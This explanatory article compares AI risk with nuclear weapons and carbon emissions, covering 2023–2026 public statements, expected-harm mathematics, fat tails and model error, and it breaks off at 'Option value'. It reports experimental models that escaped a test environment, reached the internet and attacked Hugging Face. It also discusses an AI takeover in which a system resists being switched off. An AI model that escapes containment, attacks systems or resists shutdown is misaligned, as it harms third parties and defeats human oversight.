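# Comparing AI risk with nuclear weapons and carbon emissions

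## What is compared, and for what purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and carbon emissions have little in common physically, but all three can cause harm. Politicians, scientists, company heads and forecasters compare them when they argue about what people should fear, what governments should fund and which laws they should pass. The comparison includes carbon emissions because of the climate harm they do; the electricity that data centres use is a separate subject.

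Nearly every comparison of these risks faces two difficulties. The worst outcomes are rare or impossible to undo, so a small change in an estimated probability can reverse a ranking. AI has also so far caused no harm on the scale of a nuclear war or climate change, so people have to compare the record of nuclear weapons and carbon emissions with forecasts about AI.

### The statement of 2023

The best-known public version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer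 scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build the most capable AI systems. Scholars of pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The word "alongside" matters because a person who signs is placing AI on a list of priorities, not claiming that extinction from AI is as likely as nuclear war. Two dangers can both deserve a worldwide effort even if one is a hundred times likelier than the other. Yet the Center's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went a little further. The headline writers had some excuse, because extinction does describe the scale of a harm, and a larger one than most researchers expect even from a full nuclear war.

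The signatories also didn't explain how any of this would happen, as CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* noted at the time. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, replied that there were "numerous pathways". That vagueness probably helped gather signatures from people who disagree about the pathways, but it also means the list of names is not evidence for any one of them. In the press release, Hendrycks also argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

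American politicians still cite the sentence. At a panel of American and Chinese researchers in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used it to complain that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). He also compared AI spending with the Manhattan Project, saying that four AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres that year, equal to the project's cost every three weeks. This comparison measures effort and has no direct bearing on danger.

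### The statements of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned in public that AI could kill all humans. He told Fox News that humanity knows how to control nuclear weapons, but "we don't yet know how to control AI". NDTV (2026) presented this as a claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, is a greater risk than nuclear weapons. That reading has some support, since Coxon also called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology" that humanity has created. But his remark about control could be true of both technologies and still leave open which will do more harm. Engineers can keep a warhead from going off by itself, and a warhead has no aims of its own, but governments fear nuclear war largely because people with full control of their weapons might decide to use them.

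President Donald Trump answered the alarm on 14 September in posts on his network, Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a hoax, "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". In another post, which Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* reproduced, he claimed that the people now warning about AI are the same ones who said climate change would extinguish the world. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson explained the word "hoax" to reporters by saying "we've all seen this movie before". Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Johnson added that everybody hears they will be dead in ten years, and that this is the hoax.

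Trump and Johnson are comparing warnings and say little about the hazards themselves. It is reasonable to check the track record of people who predict catastrophe, but climate change is a poor example of a failed prediction. The warming that climate scientists forecast has arrived, and RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) noted that Trump has dismissed climate change despite the scientific evidence. Johnson's argument that we are "not all going to be dead in 10 years" is also weaker than it sounds. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic who publicly backed Coxon, puts the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. If the risk is near that figure, Johnson is probably right, but the danger is still enormous.

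Sanders spoke on 15 September, shortly before a conference on AI. He was about to introduce a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. In CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, the interviewer pointed out that illegal nuclear weapons development carries the same sentence, and Sanders agreed that the analogy was exact. He hedged when comparing the dangers themselves, saying that the "potential danger" of AI was "probably greater". Gulf News read the remark as a warning about future systems, and contrasted those with nuclear weapons, which are already known to be able to kill large numbers of people in minutes.

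Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, went furthest when he told Ezra Klein, in a *New York Times* podcast interview on 29 September 2026, that AI was the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near and that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". In July 2023 he had written that the risks of AI were "real but manageable". Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, also reports his reasons, which were that AI can already help a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions and that small groups can now attempt pathogens worse than smallpox, a project that once took the resources of a state. Two days before the Klein interview, he had said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths". According to Adnkronos' *"Può causare un miliardo di morti..."*, he conceded there that 100% would be hard to reach,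 and he did not answer when asked whether AI could end humanity.

These are statements about what AI makes possible. Gates attached no probability to the billion deaths, and published models of a large nuclear war reach that figure too, so his own figure doesn't justify the phrase "look like nothing". His better argument is that almost anybody can obtain an AI model, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons. If he is right about what the models can do, the number of people who could attempt mass murder has risen steeply, which affects how likely the harm is as well as how large it could be.

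Gates also means a different event than Sanders and Coxon do. He ranks the "imminent risk" of people misusing AI above the longer-term risk of AI slipping out of human control, while the other two talk mainly about AI that escapes control. All three put AI at or near the top of the list of dangers, but proof that a chatbot can help design a virus would do little to support Sanders's case, just as a model that evaded its supervisors would do little to support Gates's.

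### Four questions in one

People who say that AI is "more dangerous than nuclear weapons" may be answering any of four questions.

They may mean that AI has the greater expected harm. Probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) for how likely an outcome is. Where events recur, analysts can get it by counting; where an event has never happened, the number expresses somebody's judgement. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

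expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of one outcome, h₁ the harm it would do, and so on through the list.

Or they may mean that AI has the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Sanders's "potential danger" and Gates's billion deaths are claims of this kind. A legislator or donor has the more practical question of where one more dollar or law would reduce harm most. The answer depends on what others already spend and on whether anyone knows a measure that works. The 2023 statement comes closest to addressing this question, though its signatories named no measure or sum. Others compare the risks to decide which past policy to copy, as Hendrycks did when he praised nuclear cooperation and Sanders did when he accepted the parallel in prison terms.

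An invented case with arbitrary numbers shows how the answers can differ. A country of ten million people faces risks from a river, a dam and a volcano over the next century.

| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Expected deaths that the next $100 million would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Dam bursts | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
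| Volcano erupts | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The river has the greatest expected harm, but the volcano has the worst outcome because it would kill everyone. The money should go to the dam, because the country has already built good dykes along the river, nobody can stop a volcano, and a new spillway would halve the chance that the dam bursts. The most useful law to copy for the dam might be the one on bridge inspection, even though bridges weren't in the ranking.

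Constantin (2026) reports in *'The most dangerous thing'* that Gates told Klein AI is a greater threat than nuclear weapons, but that his models for regulating it were drugs, aircraft and cars, all of which face safety rules as well as lawsuits. His claims about danger and regulation are independent, so he could be wrong about one and right about the other.

Hazards are also hard to rank under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Suppose half the country's volcanologists put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 100. Expected deaths from the volcano are then either 1,000 or 100,000, which makes it either the least of the three hazards or by far the greatest. More careful arithmetic will not settle which is right. Published expert estimates show that AI is in roughly this position.

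Two more terms describe the worst outcomes. A global catastrophe is an event that sets back human civilisation worldwide. Some forecasting studies define it as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, currently a little over 800 million people. Gates's billion deaths would meet that definition if they came that quickly. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through an irreversible collapse. The 2023 signatories wrote only of extinction, which is narrower than existential risk, and Gates declined to go that far. A billion deaths would leave about seven billion people alive, so an argument from his figure to extinction needs a further step.

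### The three hazards side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Carbon emissions | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm arises | A leader decides to launch, perhaps after a false alarm | Greenhouse gases slowly accumulate and warm the planet | Several disputed pathways: biological and cyber attacks, lost jobs, emotional dependence, loss of human control |
| How fast | Minutes for the blasts, years for the aftermath | Decades; much of the warming lasts for centuries | Hours for a cyberattack, years for job losses, unknown for loss of control |
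| Who causes it | Nine states, and a few people in each | Billions of people and firms in every country | A few companies that build the strongest models, anyone who misuses them, perhaps the systems themselves |
| What benefits come with it | Deterrence, in the view of the states that own them | Energy from the fuels that release the gases | Medical help, tutoring, advice for farmers, research |
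| What people have observed so far | Two cities destroyed in 1945; no use in war since | More than 1 °C of warming since the late nineteenth century, with more heatwaves and higher seas | Fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks; test models that broke out and attacked a company; no global catastrophe |

The pathways in the AI column follow the list that Gates gave in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026). He thought that everybody's list was "pretty much the same". Even if the lists are similar, people disagree about how much weight to give each entry, while there is no comparable dispute about how a warhead kills. Some people would remove an entry altogether. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, dismisses the fear that AI could destroy humanity as the belief of a "doomsday cult", according to Gulf News.

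OpenAI disclosed the attack in the last row. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that experimental models escaped their secure test environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store code. We can learn more about loss of control from this incident than from a thought experiment, though it was still very far from a global catastrophe.

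Benefits complicate the comparison more than the public statements suggest. Governments could largely separate the benefits of nuclear physics from its dangers, because reactors make electricity, warheads do not, and inspectors can tell them apart. Gates drew on both technologies when he told Vatican News in October 2026 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and also more beneficial than nuclear energy (冷眸, 2026, *比尔·盖茨最新专访*). With AI, the benefit and the danger can sit in the same model, and a safeguard against the danger may also reduce the benefit. Constantin reports Gates's complaint that Anthropic had set the filters on its models Mythos and Fable too high, so that people who ask about cancer end up with a smaller model. The benefit associated with carbon emissions comes from the energy, which a country can in principle keep while it replaces the fuel.

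The three risks also affect one another, and some harms fall under more than one. Gates told Molinari (2026), in *Bill Gates*, that stopping AI altogether would mean giving up cures for diseases and tools against climate change, so a law that reduces harm from AI may increase harm from carbon emissions. Gulf News reports that a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed in September 2026 that no AI system should make decisions on nuclear use. If an AI system did launch nuclear weapons on a false alarm, an analyst could count the deaths under nuclear weapons or under AI, but counting them under both would count every victim twice.

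## Expected harm when rare outcomes dominate

Expected harm compresses everything a hazard might do into one number. With Σ for "add up over all outcomes", the sum of probabilities times harms is

E[H] = Σ pᵢhᵢ

When harm can take any value on a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral:

E[H] = ∫ h f(h) dh

Here f(h) describes how thickly the probability lies around each level of harm h.

Expected deaths are convenient for ranking hazards, but two hazards with the same expected deaths can have little else in common. Suppose one hazard kills 100,000 people every year, while another has a 1 in 80,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. Both have expected deaths of 100,000 a year. Over a century, the first kills ten million people, and health officials can try remedies and see whether deaths fall. The second has about a 1 in 800 chance of happening in that time, so it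 will most likely kill nobody. People can't learn from experience whether a remedy against it works, because it would leave no survivors. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should be indifferent between the two, but most people have a preference, though they differ on which.

### A fat tail in numbers

Most hazards are less stark than that and produce harm in many sizes. What matters then is how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Human height has a thin tail, which is why nobody is three times as tall as the average. In a fat-tailed distribution extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is

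P(deaths > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

where m is the size of the smallest event and a is the exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. With a = 0.5, an event 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer.

In an invented class of disasters with that exponent, the minimum is 1 million deaths and the cap is 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. (The cap removes everything above 8 billion and scales up the other probabilities so that they still add to 1.) Half of these disasters kill fewer than 3.9 million people, but the mean is about 89 million. The 2% that kill more than a billion account for about 65% of expected deaths.

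| Exponent | Cap on deaths | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Chance of more than 1 billion | Share of expected deaths from events above 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 billion | 3.9 million | 89 million | 2.1% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1 billion | 3.8 million | 32 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 million | 3.3 million | 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8 billion | 8.1 million | 248 million | 6.3% | 77% |
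| 1.0 | 8 billion | 2.0 million | 9 million | 0.09% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 8 billion | 1.6 million | 3 million | 0.003% | 2% |

When the exponent is 0.5, the mean is the square root of the minimum times the cap. The mean therefore depends directly on the analyst's choice of cap, however much she knows about ordinary disasters. Lowering the cap from 8 billion to 100 million cuts the mean to a ninth and barely changes the median. Without a cap, the mean is infinite for every exponent of 1 or less. The exponent matters just as much, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 divides the mean by ten. Researchers who fit such curves to war deaths have to estimate the exponent from a limited number of wars.

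The average of a short record also tends to be too low. If a historian has data on 30 of these disasters, there is a 53% chance that none of them killed more than a billion people. In that case, the average in her record will be around 32 million deaths, about a third of the true mean, even though she has made no mistake. For AI, she would have fewer than 30 disasters to average.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

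The invented disasters were assumed to have a fat tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails arise without that assumption whenever people must learn about a possible catastrophe from limited data. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss then has no upper limit.

The argument begins with a common assumption about welfare. Let C be consumption, meaning everything that people have to live on and enjoy, with today's level set at 1. Economists often write the welfare (utility) that people get from it as

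U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

The number η (eta) measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, so with a higher η, its value rises faster as people get poorer. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

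Weitzman then looks about two centuries ahead, after climate damage has taken its toll, and writes consumption at that time as C = e^Y. He lets Y, the growth of consumption between now and then, follow a distribution such as the bell curve, with mean μ and spread s. If people knew s, they could work out how much consumption they should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in that future:

E[M] = β e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

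where β is a discount for the passage of time. This is an ordinary finite number, and thousands of articles in economics rest on formulas like it.

But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations, something like a few dozen scientific studies in the climate case. Each possible value of s has its own bell curve, and a careful analyst must average over all of them, including a few very wide ones that the data make unlikely but cannot exclude. The averaged curve, called Student's t-distribution, looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails, which shrink only as a power of Y. More data make that power larger, but with any finite amount of data the tails remain fatter than a bell curve's.

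As Y falls, the probability of a disaster shrinks as a power of Y, while the value of an extra unit to the people living through it grows exponentially. If the tail shrinks with the tenth power and η is 2, the product of the two quantities is about 0.002 at Y = −5, about 0.05 at Y = −10 and about 23,000 at Y = −20. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so E[M] is infinite.

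Y = −20 stands for consumption at two billionths of today's level, when nobody could be alive to enjoy an extra unit. Weitzman anticipated this objection. He sets a floor on consumption at the point where civilisation ends, and links it to a parameter λ (lambda), the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own end. For an individual, economists put the equivalent figure at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. The floor makes E[M] finite. Strictly, the theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

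Weitzman's numerical example shows how much the result depends on λ. He asks what share of its consumption a society should give up to escape a catastrophe of probability p. With η = 2, the share is λp/(1 + λp). For a probability of 0.5% and λ = 1,000, Weitzman gets 83% of consumption. The share falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody can observe λ for a civilisation in a market, so an analyst could defend any of these three values of λ.

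This undermines a habit of cost-benefit analysis, the method of adding up a policy's gains and losses in a common unit. Analysts usually ignore outcomes below some small probability because they assume the rest is negligible. That assumption is safe for thin-tailed distributions, but if the tail is fat, the choice of cut-off can decide the result. Under Weitzman's strict definition, any capped distribution is thin-tailed, including all those in the table above. He did not find this very reassuring, because a cap only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the cap is set.

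He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis but to justify leaving out the tail if they did so. He thought the tail might matter more than the discount rate, which sets how much weight the future gets relative to the present and which climate economists had been arguing about for years. He called his result a "generalized precautionary principle" and admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution it warranted.

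### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose own work on climate policy used the kind of analysis Weitzman was attacking, accepted the mathematics but disputed how widely it applied. He replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), having worked through the argument in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

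The draft uses building codes to explain the issue. Suppose planners keep houses 100 metres from a geological fault because of the earthquake that comes once in a century. They then consider earthquakes that come once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. The safe distance may rise gradually and level off. In this case, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, rare events matter but the planners can still choose a best distance. Or the safe distance may keep growing without limit, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, so that no best distance exists. This is strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem applies only there.

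Fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus gives declines in consumption a Pareto tail. The expected loss is then infinite only if η is at least the Pareto exponent plus one, which requires a very fat tail or very strong aversion to risk. Weitzman gets an infinite loss for any positive η because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, a far more drastic assumption. Nordhaus sees little reason to prefer that assumption. He adds that scientists also learn about the climate from physical principles, while Weitzman models learning only from a sample.

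Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is in practice from data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of his overlapping ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. The tail's exponent was about 4.2 for all the disasters, but only about 2.3 for the very worst. Using 3 as a round figure, he concludes that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

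His margin is thinner than he suggests, because at an exponent of 2.3 the threshold for η drops to 3.3, which is within the range of 2 to 5 that economists who study finance and growth commonly use. The countries in his data could also trade with neighbours, borrow and receive aid, none of which would help if the whole world collapsed at once.

Two of Nordhaus's other objections are stronger. The first is that Weitzman's welfare formula, without a floor, implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 to the power of a million, and no society would do that. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't tell us which policy to adopt, because an infinite expected loss doesn't make any particular measure infinitely valuable. If the worst asteroids are too big to deflect, they should not affect how much we spend on deflection.

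Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, but he still wanted economists to watch for tail events such as financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement". In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particulars. Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result comes from assumptions nobody would act on. But Weitzman's weaker point still holds, because the finite results depend on caps and floors that nobody can measure, which makes it hard to rank the risks.

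### Ranking several catastrophes

If two hazards both have infinite expected harm, neither is worse than the other by that measure. Halving the probability of either one leaves its expected harm unchanged, because half of infinity is still infinity. A government that took these figures literally could not choose between a treaty on warheads, a carbon tax and a law on AI.

A cap makes it possible to rank the hazards again, but the choice of cap can determine which one ranks higher. Suppose hazard A has a 1% chance per century of causing a disaster from the invented class above, with exponent 0.5. Hazard B has only a 0.5% chance, but its tail is fatter, with exponent 0.3.

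| Cap on deaths | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 billion | 316,000 | 306,000 |
| 8 billion | 894,000 | 1,238,000 |

Two analysts who agree on both probabilities and both exponents will rank A and B differently if only one of them thinks that many people would always survive. Many arguments about whether AI or nuclear war is worse depend on this kind of disagreement.

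Weitzman tried to rank such risks by how much people know about them. He listed about half a dozen whose worst cases might be as bad as that of climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". The probability of a large asteroid strike is tiny and fairly well known, because astronomers have records of orbits and past collisions. Genes that escape from modified crops would have to compete with organisms that have evolved over millions of years, which should limit the damage. Weitzman could find no precedent for a sudden injection of greenhouse gases on the present scale, and no comparable principle that would limit its damage. He therefore judged climate change the most worrying, while conceding that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He didn't work through the case of computers, but AI would also be worrying by his test today, since there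 is neither a long record of advanced systems nor an agreed theory of the limits on what they could do.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that valuing catastrophes one at a time can lead to the wrong choice, even when the numbers are finite and agreed. Its simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a later date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, η is 2, and there is no discounting. If only one catastrophe existed, society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. When there are two, people expect to be poorer and so value each unit of consumption more, which raises the share they would give up to avert one to 40%. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because each further sacrifice is harder once they have given up 40%.

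If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because its benefit is 40%. With η above 1, total welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −4.73 if it averts both and −4.62 if it averts exactly one. The best policy is therefore to avert only one, although the two are identical.

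The general rule that Martin and Pindyck derive is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let wᵢ be the largest share of consumption that society would pay to avert catastrophe i, and τᵢ the share that averting it costs. They convert both into utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes for which (1 + sum of the Bᵢ) divided by (product of the (1 + Kᵢ)) is largest. Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can miss this set. In one of their examples, one catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The ratio is 1.33 for averting only the biggest, 1.37 for averting all three, and 1.41 for averting only the two smaller ones.

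They also tried the rule on seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative and largely illustrative. With η = 2, society should act against a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not against a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If η, which represents the attitude to risk, rises to 4 and the hazard figures stay the same, society should also act against the climate catastrophe, but no longer against bioterrorism or storms. The amount worth paying to avert the climate catastrophe rises from 4.8% of consumption to 18%, because it is rare but severe, and a higher η gives more weight to severe losses.

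Neither nuclear war nor AI is among the seven. The method also fails if tails are too fat, because the sums become infinite again, so it does not solve Weitzman's problem. The interaction matters mainly for measures that take a noticeable share of the world's income, as rebuilding the energy system or giving up advanced AI might. A research programme or an inspection agency would not, so people can judge it on its own merits, much as they would judge a dam.

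### When the calculation itself may be wrong

So far each hazard has come with a probability, however rough. Somebody had to produce that number by an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took up this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper of 2010 about risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

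P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster (X) given that the report's reasoning is correct (A). The public wants to know P(X), the probability of disaster whether or not that reasoning is correct.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, and one in a thousand reports of this quality contains a serious flaw. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 billionths to the total risk. The contribution from the possibility that it is flawed depends on how likely the catastrophe would be in that case. If that probability is also one in a thousand, the contribution is one in a million, and the total risk is about a thousand times the published figure. For the published figure to be roughly right, the catastrophe would have to be less likely than one in a million even if the argument were flawed.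 Calculating the risk to another decimal place therefore doesn't help, but a second argument that relies on different assumptions can help a lot.

A flaw in the argument removes a reason for confidence and leaves people to fall back on whatever else they know, but it does not mean that disaster will follow. Correcting for possible flaws raises very low risk estimates and lowers high ones. For example, if someone calculates a 10% risk from AI but has only a 50% chance of reasoning correctly, and the risk is one in a thousand if the reasoning is wrong, the formula gives about 5%.

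The official risk estimate for the space shuttle *Challenger* was too low. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls that NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put it at about 1 in 100. A manager who gave the official figure a 90% chance of being right, and the engineers' figure the other 10%, should have estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the official figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

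### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists developing the atomic bomb faced an early case of having to calculate whether a technology could cause human extinction. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, reported this concern to his superior Arthur Compton, and Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think the reaction could not sustain itself.

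Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest version of the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would radiate away. Even under assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the gas would lose more energy than it gained. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In terms of the formula, they had shown that P(X|A) was practically zero and admitted that P(A) was less than one.

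Popular accounts often say the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, a figure that comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. The Los Alamos report contains no such probability. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been above three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. In his own memoir, published three years earlier, Compton describes the alarm of 1942 without that figure and says he and Oppenheimer agreed that the work could continue only if the calculations firmly ruled out an explosion of the air or the sea. Bethe later denied in print that there had been any real chance of ignition. The figure is best read as a secondhand report of the threshold Compton remembered, and it should not appear in a table as the measured risk of the first nuclear test.

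The physicists were right that a bomb would not ignite the air, but bomb designers made other serious mistakes. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Castle Bravo test with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That failure doesn't directly give P(not A) for the ignition argument, but it came from the same weapons programme and the same branch of physics, so one in a thousand seems low for the chance of a serious flaw.

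### Do tiny probabilities then decide everything?

Together, these arguments seem to imply that whoever describes the largest disaster wins. No probability is ever quite zero, somebody can always question the calculation, and a large enough loss will outweigh any small probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger demands a wallet in return for an astronomical reward, and raises the promised reward until even a tiny degree of belief makes it rational to hand it over. Price raises the practical worry that, if tiny probabilities matter, a claim of a large enough disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything.

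Pascal's mugging is mostly a problem for those who give future generations full weight, and less so for those who compare deaths in this century. If the worst case is the death of everyone now alive, a probability of one in a billion means eight expected deaths. Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That corresponds to 800 expected deaths, which is terrible but would not dominate a national budget. Tiny probabilities produce huge expected harm when the possible harm is unlimited or extremely large. If we count the ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same one-in-a-billion probability means ten million expected lost lives.

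One popular remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but small risks can add up. Suppose a government disregards any risk below one in 100,000. If it assesses a machine one day at a time, it will ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe, even though the chance over a century is about 3.6%. Weitzman objected to such cut-offs because analysts who drop a small, imprecise probability are in effect setting it to exactly zero.

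Asking what supports the probability is more promising. The mugger offers only his word, and if our belief in him falls at least as fast as his promise grows, the expected payoff never gets large. Scientists who warn of a specific mechanism offer more than their word. The same test guards against abuse of the model-error formula, because the possibility that an argument is wrong raises the estimated risk only if there is an independent reason to think that the catastrophe would be likely in that case. Teller had such a reason, since nitrogen nuclei can fuse.

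Precautions can also have bad tails, meaning unlikely but disastrous outcomes. Weitzman asked how the bad tail of climate change should compare with those of nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet). A ban on advanced AI might likewise deprive the world of a defence against a future pandemic. We shouldn't expect these possibilities to cancel out exactly, but anyone who cites a remote disaster on one side has to look for remote disasters on the other.

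Price's main answer is that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many experts think the probability of disaster is far from tiny. He adds that wrongly dismissing the risk would do so much harm that the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. This asymmetry is persuasive for cheap precautions but weaker for expensive ones, where a false alarm is also costly. It also doesn't show that the experts' estimates are reliable. But under the model-error formula, a sceptic who wants to bring a risk of 10%, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, below one in a million must be more than 99.999% sure that the argument behind it is wrong.

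## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Someone who distrusts every published probability might prefer to wait until researchers know more. Waiting makes sense only if people can still change course then, so comparing hazards also requires considering which harms people can undo. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost within the period in question.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

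Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, since nobody would be left to repair the damage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that an AI takeover would also be final, even if people survived, because a system that had taken control to pursue its own goals would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Engineers would therefore have to get its goals right on the first attempt.

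Other harms last for centuries but leave people alive to adapt. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. If emissions stopped tomorrow, most further warming would stop, but temperatures would stay close to their peak for centuries. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, so part of this damage is irreversible only because removal is too expensive today, though no amount of money would bring back an extinct species.

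Building nuclear warheads can be reversed until somebody uses them. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990, and the United States and Russia have scrapped tens of thousands since the Cold War. A state that disarms can rearm because the knowledge of how to make a bomb remains, but it would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can look for.

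With AI, the main difficulty is that a model cannot be recalled once its weights are published. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can quickly withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards. Once it publishes them, other people can keep copies and train the safeguards away. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both carry irreversible risks, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while released weights spread easily. The largest models do need expensive chips, which governments can try to control, though chips have many more harmless uses than weapons-grade uranium.

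These meanings are easy to confuse. Published weights can't be recalled even if they are harmless, so publication is not itself a harm. But the developer loses the chance to respond if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Option value

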